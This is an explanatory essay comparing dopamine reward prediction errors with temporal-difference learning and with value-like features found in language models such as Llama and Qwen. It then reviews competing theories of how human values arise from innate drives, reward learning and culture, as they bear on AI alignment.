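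Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated the blocking experiment in rats but used light to activate dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the second cue, as expected if the extra dopamine supplied the missing error. Other researchers briefly silenced the neurons and found that this affected learning much as a disappointing outcome would.

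Most human evidence is less direct, because brain scanners measure blood flow, not dopamine. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) compared people and macaques doing the same task. In both species, the errors of a fitted learning model correlated with activity in parts of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that receives much of the brain's dopamine. In 2016, Kenneth Kishida and colleagues measured dopamine directly in the striatum of people undergoing brain surgery. They found an error signal, but it also reflected what the person would have earned by choosing differently, which the basic equation leaves out.

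### Findings that complicate the match

Some dopamine signals seem unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, near the front, behaved like a reward prediction error. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and did not change when rewards were larger or smaller than expected.

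This second signal shrank as the mice settled into the task. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice made the same movement as before. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse did and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a mouse turns left after low tones 90% of the time, another left turn produces an error of only 0.1.

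To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice responded to a sound. This made the mice more likely to repeat that response, whereas stimulation in the ventral striatum did not. Mice that lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly and never became as accurate as other mice.

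An action prediction error alone cannot lead an animal to food, because it strengthens whatever the animal keeps doing. Greenstreet and colleagues' model pairs it with the reward prediction error, so that the mouse comes to repeat the rewarded action. If people have a similar system, they may keep doing some things because they have done them often, and a copy of their reward function would not capture those habits.

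The speed of learning is also a problem. In temporal-difference learning, the modeler is free to choose the learning rate $\alpha$. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the time between rewards seems to determine it. They played thirsty mice a short tone and then gave them sugar water, waiting one minute between trials for one group and ten minutes for another. The one-minute group needed 94 trials on average before the tone made them lick in anticipation, and the ten-minute group needed only 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half.

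Dopamine's response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Burke and colleagues found the same tenfold difference between gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and a similar effect with electric shocks. If the learning rate is proportional to the time $T$ between rewards, so that $\alpha = kT$, the amount learned in an hour is roughly

$$\frac{3600}{T} \times kT = 3600\,k$$

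with $T$ in seconds. The time between rewards cancels out, so giving the mice ten times as many rewards per hour gained them nothing. Someone could reproduce this in a temporal-difference model by choosing a different $\alpha$ for each group, but the theory gives no reason why the two values should differ by a factor of ten.

Burke and colleagues favor a retrospective account of learning, related to a theory that Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022. A temporal-difference learner estimates what will follow a cue. A retrospective learner waits for a reward and then asks which cues came before it. Suppose the key turns every evening but mango follows only one evening in ten. The chance of mango given the key is 0.1, while the chance that the key came before any given mango is 1. Bayes' rule connects the two:

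$$P(\text{mango} \mid \text{key}) = \frac{P(\text{key} \mid \text{mango})\,P(\text{mango})}{P(\text{key})}$$

An animal that learns by working backward from a reward to its possible causes has to search its memory only after the rare events that matter to it. On this account, dopamine reflects the causal relation between a cue and a reward, and resembles a reward prediction error in simple tasks. Because rewards trigger the learning, the time between them can control how fast the animal learns. Burke and colleagues show that such a model explains their results.

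Their experiments paired one cue with one outcome, so we don't yet know whether the same rule governs more complex learning. But temporal-difference learning has had its greatest success with such simple pairings, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

Researchers also dispute what happens during training. In the mango example, the error passes through the bag on its way to the key, so the simplest version of the theory predicts that the dopamine burst shifts gradually backward from the reward to the cue. Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, report that one experiment found this shift and two others did not. Versions of the theory in which the learner keeps a fading memory of recent events predict little or no gradual shift, so its absence does not refute the theory as a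 whole.

Cone and colleagues' deeper objection is to how temporal-difference models represent time. The child has a bag to mark the stage between key and mango, but in most experiments nothing happens between the cue and the reward. A temporal-difference learner then needs an internal clock that starts at the cue, and standard models assume that every possible cue has its own clock before the animal knows which cues matter. Cone and colleagues propose that the brain instead learns these timing signals from experience. In their model, dopamine resembles a reward prediction error but is not identical to one.

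### What the theory's defenders can explain

Dudhabhate and Costa describe how defenders of the theory have answered many of these findings by extending it. The simplest reply is to narrow the claim to certain dopamine neurons. Dopamine neurons differ in their genes, targets and activity, and those whose activity most resembles reward prediction errors run from the midbrain to the ventral striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues also found reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, so their result adds a second teaching signal rather than replacing the first.

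Dopamine also climbs steadily as a rat approaches a reward it fully expects, which seemed to contradict the theory because its basic version predicts no error there. But if the rat's value estimates rise more and more steeply near the goal, each step produces another positive error. With values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and no discounting, the errors are 1, 2 and 4, which would look like a ramp.

Dopamine neurons can also respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth, and their response to a particular food drops as soon as that food loses its appeal. A learner with a single value function would have to relearn the value of every cue that predicted the food. Several groups, including one led by Beren Millidge, therefore propose that the brain keeps several value functions at once. In Millidge's version, the body's needs set the weight $m_i$ of each:

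$$V(s) = \sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Suppose the key has a value of 4 for food and 1 for company. When the child is hungry and both weights are 1, the key is worth 5. After a large dinner, the weight for food might drop to 0, and the key would immediately be worth 1, without any new learning.

Dudhabhate and Costa think that other findings need a different theory altogether. Dopamine contributes to learning even without reward, such as learning that one neutral cue follows another, and it affects how readily an animal forms new associations with a cue. Perhaps dopamine signals errors in many kinds of predictions, including predictions of reward. Costa's own experiments support this view, so the review is not neutral. But Dudhabhate and Costa also call the resemblance between dopamine and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

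Both statements can be true because, as they point out, dopamine mostly follows the simple equation in tasks that the equation can solve. There is strong evidence that brains compute something close to a reward prediction error and learn from it, but much weaker evidence that this is all dopamine does, or that brains run the algorithm that engineers wrote down.

### Error signals in a language model

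Engineers have built temporal-difference learning into many AI systems, including a backgammon program of the 1990s that played at a master level. To the extent that the brain uses the same rule, these systems share it because people put it there. AI research has also influenced neuroscience. In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues drew on a newer algorithm that predicts a range of possible rewards, and found evidence in mice that dopamine neurons likewise differ in how optimistic their predictions are.

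A similar finding in a network that learned to predict text is more surprising. Language models can often learn a new task from examples in the prompt while their parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, learns from rewards in this way.

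In the first task, Llama was prompted to maximize its points. Each round, it chose left or right twice and then received points. Over 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random choices, Llama often found the best route, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A temporal-difference learner fitted Llama's choices better than a learner that used only immediate reward, and far better than one that repeated earlier choices.

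The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a model's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, about two fifths of the way through the model, correlated at 0.58 with the fitted learner's temporal-difference errors. Its activity rose sharply when Llama received an unexpected reward or ended up somewhere unexpected.

Setting this feature to zero made Llama earn fewer points and behave less like a temporal-difference learner. Removing the feature in the same part of the model that correlated least with the errors did not make its behavior less like one. Forcing the error feature to a strongly negative value also weakened the signals in later layers that corresponded to errors and expected rewards. The model was using the signal, so the correlation is unlikely to be a coincidence.

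In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of other learners in a small grid. It predicted the same moves more accurately when the prompt included the true rewards rather than random ones. Deactivating four error-like features clearly reduced its accuracy, while deactivating four control features in the same layers had little effect.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of words generated by a random walk through a hidden network of 15 points, and predicted the next word. Some of its features again behaved like temporal-difference errors, this time in predictions about which points would come up later. Each point had about four neighbors, so even perfect knowledge of the network would make only about 25% of predictions correct. Deactivating one error-like feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. This parallels the view that dopamine signals errors about more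 than reward, and suggests that the computation serves prediction in general, including prediction of reward.

The evidence is good for this model in these tasks, but limited. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task and studied only one language model in depth. The correlation of 0.58, the best match among many features, accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors. In a rat, a burst of dopamine helps to change the connections between neurons, so the rat still knows about the cue the next day. The error feature in Llama, however, changes only later activity in the same conversation, and the model loses everything it learned from the points when the conversation ends.

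### Units that follow the chance of a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for reward signals in models that were solving problems. They define the value of a partly written solution as the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r \mid s_t\,\right], \qquad r = 1 \text{ if the final answer is correct, otherwise } 0$$

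Xu and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to estimate this chance from a layer's activity, then kept only the units the probe relied on most. With fewer than 1% of a layer's units, the probe did about as well as with all of them. They call these units "value neurons". They used a similar method to find "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows changes in the chance of success. If a paragraph of reasoning raises that chance from 40 to 80%, the prediction error is about 0.4. In their examples, the activity of one such unit peaked when the model reached a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

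To test whether the model needs the value neurons, the researchers switched off 1% of the units in one layer at a time. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, that had been further trained by reward. With no units switched off, it solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Units set to zero (1% of one layer) | Average accuracy over four layers | Range |
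|---|---|---|
| "Value neurons" | 20.3% | 1.2–37.0% |
| Random units | 74.6% | 73.4–77.0% |
| Units most useful for predicting the next word | 76.4% | 75.2–77.4% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% | 61.6–75.4% |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a standard method for finding important ones | 65.8% | 48.2–74.8% |

The drop is large, and the controls show that removing just any 1% of units does not cause it. But this doesn't show that the units matter because they represent value. A student who loses all sense of how an exam is going can still do long division, so the fall to 1.2% suggests that some of these units also carry information the model needs to do the mathematics.

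Xu and colleagues partly answer this. When they switched off the value neurons in one layer, accuracy fell by 16 to 40 percentage points on three reasoning tests but barely changed on two tests of factual recall. However, general damage could produce the same pattern, because reasoning takes many steps and small faults can add up. If damage spoiled one step in ten, a one-step answer would be unaffected 90% of the time, but a ten-step solution only about 35%.

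The researchers describe their interventions as preliminary. They warn that the selection of units might change if they trained the probe on different answers, or might partly reflect which units have unusually large activity. They also say that the names are analogies and do not establish a biological correspondence. Before the model starts writing, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. Across eight combinations of model and test, they ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for question length alone.

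Training by reward did not create these units either. When Xu and colleagues compared the reward-trained model with the one it came from, the top 1% of value neurons overlapped by 28%, against the 0.5% expected by chance. A model that learned from text alone apparently already has some information about whether it is likely to succeed.

"Value" in this work means the chance of a correct answer. This is close to a value function in the technical sense, but it doesn't show whether the model cares about being correct. The model's connections stay the same while it runs, so the units called dopamine neurons don't teach it anything then. In training by reward, a separate program scores the model's answers and adjusts its connections. A model could improve this way without any units that resemble dopamine neurons.

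### Comparing trained agents with people

A more direct approach is to train a network by reward and compare its activity with that of people doing the same task. *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain* (Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel, 2026) took this approach. While in a scanner, 23 people played the arcade games Breakout, Space Invaders and Enduro, a racing game. The researchers then showed recordings of these games to deep Q-networks, which had trained on the same games without human data. Deep Q-networks use temporal-difference methods to learn to estimate the future score for each possible move.

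An encoding model based on the networks predicted brain activity best in regions that turn what a person sees into movement. It also significantly predicted activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps control behavior. SEED, the most advanced of the three networks, predicted activity better than the other two, especially in areas that plan movement. Its early layers corresponded more to early visual areas, and its later layers to areas further along the path to action.

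This is evidence that people and reward-trained networks represent some of the same information when they play. It is weaker evidence that they learn alike, since SEED trained on about 40 billion frames and averaged 768 points in Breakout, while the participants practiced for 35 minutes and averaged 70. SEED also had a memory for earlier parts of the game, which the other networks lacked, so its better match may have come from that rather than greater skill.

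The detailed comparisons did not include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where activity tracks how much a person values the available options. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* found that activity there matched values that shifted over a series of choices better than fixed values. According to *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes training AI with such signals, the region also encodes more abstract things, such as the value of the rule a person is following.

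A closer test would compare an agent's estimates with activity in this region as a person and the agent learn the same new task. It would also have to change the value of the rewards partway through, for example by letting the person eat their fill. If the agent's estimates matched the person's only before the meal, the two would have learned the same facts about the task but assigned different values to its rewards.

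### The same rule with a different reward

Two learners can share an update rule exactly and have nothing in common in what counts as reward. Suppose that learner B gets a reward of $-r$ whenever learner A gets $r$, and that both start with all their values at 0. If B's values are the negative of A's at any point, then its next error is

$$\delta_B = -r + \gamma\,(-V_A(s')) - (-V_A(s)) = -\delta_A$$

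Each update preserves the relation, so B's values remain the negative of A's as long as both go through the same events. For a child who hates mango, the sound of the key would have a value of $-1$ after many evenings, and every number in the table of her learning would have the opposite sign. A neuroscientist who knew what each child liked would find perfect temporal-difference errors in both children.

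The same holds if one learner gets a reward when a crying friend calms down and the other when the friend cries harder. Once they could choose for themselves, they would act differently and their experiences would diverge.

Conversely, learners can differ in how they learn and still come to want the same thing. The two groups of mice in Burke and colleagues' study learned at very different rates per trial but ended up licking about equally often when they heard the tone. Sugar water will be just as attractive to a thirsty mouse if the retrospective account replaces temporal-difference learning as the explanation of how the mouse learns.

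The learning rule can still affect behavior. An animal that learns from action prediction errors may keep a habit after its reward stops, and a learner that generalizes differently may apply a lesson learned with one friend to all friends or to none. Engineers who copied the brain's rule might therefore better predict how quickly an AI system would learn something, or how hard it would be to unlearn. But what the system learned to pursue would depend on $r$, which the equation takes as given.

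In each of these experiments, something outside the learning rule determined $r$. Sugar water was a reward for Burke and colleagues' mice because the mice were thirsty. Points were a reward for Llama because its prompt included an instruction to maximize them, and a correct answer counted as a reward for Qwen because researchers scored it as one.

*Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* points out that what something is worth to a person depends on their goals and context as well as on the state of their body, so $r$ is also hard to write down for people. An engineer who perfectly reproduced the child's learning rule would still need to know the child's innate drives.

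## Where do human values come from in the brain?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much of human kindness comes from innate drives, such as when a child brings half a mango to her crying friend. Steven Byrnes thinks people have a rich set of inborn social drives and that compassion depends on them. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner think much cruder rewards are enough, because people learn the rest from experience. Beren Millidge thinks most values are concepts people absorb through language and culture. All four accept that the cortex learns most of its content after birth and that reward shapes what people do.

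### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. *Two subsystems* (2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, assigns more than 90% of the human brain to the first group, the learning subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Evolution gave these regions their learning rules and general layout, but their adjustable connections start out random. The regions' early outputs are of little use to a baby and improve with experience.

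The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which holds innate drives and reflexes. Byrnes compares it to the part of tax software that lists which forms each state requires, because it consists of many specific rules that each meet a separate need. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain.

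The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem partly through reward signals, including those that dopamine carries. It also trains what Byrnes calls short-term predictors, small circuits mostly in the striatum and amygdala that each learn to anticipate a particular inborn reaction. Suppose a spider runs across the floor near a child. A detector in her brainstem responds to the movement and makes her jump. A predictor then learns which patterns of activity in her cortex go with that reaction. Eventually the word "spider" can make her nervous even with no spider in the room.

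This division resembles Paul MacLean's "triune brain", a discredited 1960s theory that evolution added new layers on top of a reptile brain. Byrnes's version doesn't depend on that history. The earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems, and even fruit flies have a region that seems to learn from scratch. But the proportions changed. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of a human's.

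Byrnes doesn't think a large learning subsystem leads to kindness, and suspects that people who know what is wrong but don't care lack some of the usual social drives.

### How an inborn circuit could recognize a sad friend

A dark shape expanding overhead is often a diving bird. In mice, a brainstem detector for such shapes connects directly to a circuit for running away. Evolution could not have connected the visual cortex to that circuit in the same way. The cortex learns its patterns after birth, so the neurons that come to encode a bird differ from mouse to mouse.

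"My friend is sad" is a harder case, because no simple shape or sound always accompanies it. The child might work it out from her friend's tears, something her father tells her, or an empty chair at a birthday party. The pattern that encodes this thought in her cortex depends on what she has learned, so her genes can't specify it in advance. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem: inborn circuits have to react to the right learned concepts, although nothing labels those concepts for them.

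Goslings show how a crude detector could solve a simple version of the problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns to follow a conspicuous object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that an inborn detector for roughly mother-like objects trains a predictor during those hours. The training then stops, and the gosling keeps following whatever the predictor learned to recognize.

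For feelings, Byrnes starts from the overlap between thinking about oneself and thinking about someone else. Take a predictor whose output is $p = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a pattern in the cortex and $w$ is a set of weights. After each event, the predictor compares its output with the actual pain reaction $y$ and corrects the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(y - p)\,x$$

Suppose the pattern has three units, for "me", "him" and "scraped knee". When the child falls, the pattern is (1, 0, 1) and $y = 1$. After many falls, weights that began at 0 approach (0.5, 0, 0.5), so the predictor's output approaches the correct value of 1. When her friend falls, the pattern is (0, 1, 1), and the same weights give 0.5. She winces a little, although nothing has happened to her. Byrnes calls this brief, involuntary reaction a transient empathetic simulation.

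The echo would not last if the predictor kept learning the same way. The child is not in pain when her friend falls, so $y = 0$, and the predictor's output of 0.5 would count as an error. After enough falls by both children, its weights would approach (0.67, −0.33, 0.33), which give 1 for her falls and 0 for his. An inborn circuit would also need a way to distinguish the echo from her own pain.

Byrnes proposes a solution to both difficulties in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*:

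1. Detectors in the brainstem respond to another person's face, voice or way of walking and switch on a signal that means "thinking of another person". Short-term predictors learn to switch it on when she merely thinks of her friend.
2. This signal briefly draws attention away from her own bodily sensations. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever feeling fits her thoughts, which is how her friend seems to feel.
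3. A predictor that has learned from her own feelings converts this into a signal of pleasure or displeasure. It learns only while she attends to her own body, so it does not unlearn the echo.
4. The steering subsystem receives the signal of displeasure together with the signal for another person, and can respond to the displeasure as someone else's.

The response depends on whether the steering subsystem classes the other person as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes presents this as a diagram, but a formula captures the main idea:

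$$r_{\text{social}} = a\,f\,p$$

Now $p$ is the other person's apparent pleasure, $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and $a$ is how much seems to be at stake. If $a = 1$ and $f = 0.8$, the child gets a reward of −0.8 when a friend cries with $p = -1$. If giving him half a mango raises $p$ to 0.5, the reward rises to 0.4, and this gain of 1.2 might outweigh the lost sugar. If he were an enemy with $f = -0.8$, his tears would produce a reward of +0.8. The child would recognize his sadness equally well in both cases, so this circuit could produce the same difference as the one between the kind and cruel systems.

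The circuit might also explain why people want others to admire them. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with the child is usually thinking about her, so she would learn to seek situations where people feel pleased while thinking of her. Byrnes later named the two resulting drives Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and hopes that AI designers can learn from them.

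Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems and the short-term predictors, less confident about the empathetic simulations, and regards the social circuits as speculative. In the version posted in May 2026, Byrnes still calls the account a sketch. Nobody has identified the neurons that would signal "thinking of another person", though Byrnes guesses that they are in the hypothalamus. Researchers could look for them by finding the brainstem's face detectors and tracing their outputs.

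Animal experiments make inborn social drives plausible but don't confirm this circuit. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that rats free a restrained rat only when they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes points out that this behavior might not require empathetic simulation, because a happy rat's squeak could be rewarding in itself. Byrnes also allows that the symbol grounding problem might have no solution of this kind, in which case some of the concepts involved may not be learned from scratch.

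### Cell types in the steering subsystem

The two-subsystem model has recently gained support from counts of cell types. In 2023, several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that classified individual cells by which genes were active in them. They found the greatest variety deep in the brain, in places such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while different areas of the cortex mostly repeated the same few types. For decades, many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to contain the greatest variety of neurons, and one of them, Richard Masland, had estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types.

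Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe the contrast as two power laws. If a region has $N$ neurons, the number of cell types grows roughly as

$$\text{types} \propto N^{\beta}$$

They find that $\beta$, the exponent relating a region's number of neuron types to its number of neurons, is well below 1 in learning regions and above 1 in steering regions. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, for example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

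Chen and Macosko attribute this to what each subsystem does. A general learning algorithm can handle faces in one area and music in another, so the cortex can expand by adding copies of the same circuit. This would also help explain how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in about six million years. Inborn rules, however, have no general solution. A circuit for thirst needs different inputs and outputs from a circuit for nausea, so each has to evolve separately.

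In one interpretation, the steering subsystem is the animal's reward function. A chess program can learn from a single rule that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but an animal has many ways to fail and may die before it can learn from a mistake. Its reward function therefore has to cover many specific dangers and needs. Experiments support part of this interpretation. Researchers have produced thirst, itching, nausea and something like loneliness in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. People have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus.

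The cell counts don't show how much of this variety serves reward. One of Chen and Macosko's main examples is swallowing, which requires precise control of dozens of muscles but reveals little about what an animal wants. The retina also has dozens of specialized cell types, which process light. The thalamus, which passes signals to and from the cortex, is also varied, but Chen and Macosko do not include it in the steering subsystem. There is therefore good evidence for a complex set of inborn circuits, but they could include a fairly simple reward function alongside many reflexes.

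The atlases are also based on mice, so they can't show which social drives people have. Chen and Macosko list compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, but counting cells could not establish that either is innate. They acknowledge that the steering subsystem is still largely unmapped.

Chen and Macosko did not arrive at the model independently. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and helping during the writing, and they thank Adam Marblestone, whose essay on the brain's training signals makes a similar argument. The cell types are independent evidence, because researchers classified them by gene activity rather than by this theory. But the agreement among Byrnes, Marblestone, and Chen and Macosko about what the pattern means should count as roughly one opinion.

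Chen and Macosko note that the steering subsystem changes the strength of competing drives in response to events such as puberty, weight gain or a rise in social rank. A copy of a person's reward function made in childhood would therefore differ from one made at twenty.

### Values that grow from simple rewards

Pope and Turner's shard theory, from 2022, also starts from a learning brain with inborn rewards, but it requires much less of the rewards. It makes three assumptions:

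1. Most of the brain's circuits learn from scratch, starting from roughly random connections.
2. The brain builds its picture of the world by learning to predict what it will sense.
3. The brain also learns by reinforcement, using crude reward circuits that the genome specifies.

Pope supports the first assumption by comparing quantities of information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store at most about 750 megabytes, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify the strength of each connection separately. It could still encode elaborate inborn circuits, since a short program can generate a large structure, but most of the brain's detailed knowledge must come from outside the genome.

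Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. The sweetness triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it. At first, the baby learns to grab a pouch in front of her. Later, she learns to turn towards a pouch at her side and, once she can picture where things are, to look for one in another room. The result is a "juice shard", a set of learned tendencies that influences her decisions when juice seems available. Pope and Turner think that values in general are influences like this, each active in certain contexts.

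*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, applies this to friendship. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the smile triggers a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, and eventually the person seeks out the friend's company. Shard theory explains how a reward develops into a value, but it leaves open why a smile is rewarding and how crude the original reward can be. A smile could become rewarding through association with food and comfort, or there could be an inborn social drive of the kind Byrnes proposes.

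Shard theory implies that people need not want reward itself. In the 1950s, experimenters put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to switch on the current. With an electrode in the right place, rats pressed the lever until they were exhausted and ignored food even when starving. Many people know that such stimulation exists, yet few want it for themselves. If shard theory is right, this is because they value things like friends and work, which an electrode would not help, and have never had the experience that would make them value the electrode. This explanation fits people who have not tried such stimulation better than those who have, since people who take drugs that act on the same circuits often come to want them very much.

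Attention follows past reward in a similar way. In 2016, Brian Anderson and colleagues had people search for colored circles, some of which earned them money. The rewarded colors later caught their attention more readily, and the effect was stronger in people who released more dopamine. This supports the idea that reward leaves habits that depend on context. The claim that lasting values such as honesty form in the same way goes much further.

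### What heritability can and cannot show

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in 2022 that shard theory makes people too much like blank slates. Values differ between people partly because of their genes. A review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49, and for political values the figure is around 0.4. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences:

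$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to genes}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Researchers often estimate heritability ($h^2$) by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the relevant genetic variation. If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, then $h^2$ is roughly $2 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.4$.

Miller also pointed out that the heritability of many traits rises with age. For intelligence, it is about 0.2 in infancy and 0.8 in adulthood. Miller argued that the influence of genes should shrink as people get older if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest.

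Turner replied that a heritable trait need not be hardwired. Mathematical ability is heritable too, but evolution can't have built in knowledge of algebra. Genes might instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn or how their connections start out. Pope added that reward circuits can differ between people and keep acting throughout life. A reinforcement-learning program behaves randomly at first, and its behavior comes to reflect its fixed reward function only through training. Genetic influence on a person's values could likewise grow as the person learns.

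These replies answer the objection that heritability contradicts shard theory. If one child finds company slightly more rewarding than another, years of learning could turn that difference into very different lives. But heritability can't confirm the theory either, because Byrnes would expect the same figures if the inborn drives were many and detailed. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to find out how specific the inborn rewards are. A reward for any familiar face and a reward for a friend's relief could both be heritable, but they would require very different circuits.

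The cell atlases provide some evidence for a complex set of drives, which fits poorly with the claim that the rewards are crude. Shard theory could accept a longer list of rewards without much change, because its central claim is about how people learn from them.

*Shard theory: is it true for humans?* raises the separate problem that reward learning is only one of several ways people learn. A child on her way to the juice can stop because she remembers that it belongs to someone else. A plan or principle can influence her from the top down, and she may have learned it from a conversation, without ever being rewarded for acting on it. A shard theorist could call the principle another shard, but would then have to explain how it gained influence without a history of reward. The essay suggests that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans come from what others tell or show them.

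Its comparison with dogs supports the opposite conclusion. Dogs' brains have most of the same parts as ours, yet a dog with the same experiences as a child would probably develop quite different values. Something inborn must therefore matter a good deal, whether the reward function, the capacity to learn, or both.

### Values that come through language and culture

In *Computational anatomy of human values*, Millidge suggests that people form their values mainly by learning from others. On this account, values are mainly concepts in the cortex that people learn largely through language and connect to good or bad feelings. The word "justice", for instance, gets its meaning from stories, arguments and other words, and a person can come to act on the concept without any inborn drive for justice. Millidge presents this as speculation that is probably wrong in many details.

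Millidge's argument depends on the claim that inborn rewards give little guidance once a person's basic needs are met. Hunger drives a starving person to look for food, but someone who is warm, fed and safe has many options that feel about equally rewarding. Millidge thinks people then take goals from their picture of the world, which culture has helped shape, and use their reward system to pursue them. This would explain why people change their values after a conversation, or hold values that contradict one another.

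Byrnes disagrees that inborn rewards become so weak. A well-fed person still wants to impress friends, and Byrnes considers that desire as basic as the desire for food. Byrnes also doubts that words are essential, since a person can value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge answers that "linguistic" was meant to cover abstract concepts in general, and that even the drive for status works through them. People gain status by living up to what those around them admire, so the same drive could produce a monk in one society and a soldier in another.

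Experiments show that people and animals can come to want things that had no value for them at first. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) describes a study in which rats learned that a visual cue was followed by sugar water. The researchers then gave the rats the sugar together with a chemical that made them sick. Later, the rats still repeatedly pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the rats now wanted the cue for its own sake, since they no longer had a reason to want the sugar.

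Temporal-difference learning could also explain the pressing. The rats had learned a high value for the cue and had not seen it since the sugar became unpleasant, so they had no chance to correct that value. If the cue's value began at 1 and the learning rate was 0.5, each unrewarded press would halve it, to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If pressing faded at about this rate, that would suggest the rats were acting on an outdated prediction. Pressing that continued indefinitely would be better evidence of a new goal.

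A study of children aged three to five bears more directly on how culture shapes values. At first, the children did no better at a task when correct answers earned them a plastic disc. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to get them. Afterwards, the discs improved their performance. Rigoli and Lennon think that the children inferred that others wanted the discs and adopted the same goal. The children might instead have wanted the discs as a means to an end, supposing that they were useful for something.

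Rigoli and Lennon combine these kinds of learning to explain how a society shapes what its members want. A medieval French serf might come to value obedience because the local lord punished him, because he heard stories of others who suffered for disobeying, or because he saw his neighbors obey. If the lord's power disappeared, the serf would start to learn something else from direct experience, but imitating his neighbors would slow the change. Rigoli and Lennon also propose that people tend to adopt the goals of others who are skilled, high in status or similar to themselves.

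In this account, culture adds to inborn incentives without replacing them. Punishment can teach obedience only because pain is already bad, and imitation requires some inborn tendency to copy. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses a middle position in which inborn emotional learning mechanisms let people acquire their culture's values quickly. The wish for approval that Byrnes describes could be one of these mechanisms. The child might share her mango because a friend's sadness is unpleasant to her, because sharing has won her smiles before, and because her father has told her many times that friends share.

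This mixed view fits the evidence best. Twin studies and the cell atlases make a purely cultural account implausible. Differences between societies and the experiments on acquired goals show that inborn drives don't determine what people come to value. How much inborn drives and learning each contribute is unknown, and probably differs between values such as love of one's children and belief in free speech.

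### Similarity in one place, drives in another

If Millidge is right, many human values are in the cortical regions that researchers have compared with language models. A close match there could show that a model has the relevant concepts and the associations between them, but not whether those concepts guide the model's choices. If Byrnes is right, human drives are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a match in the cortex can show only that a model has the concepts those drives attach to.

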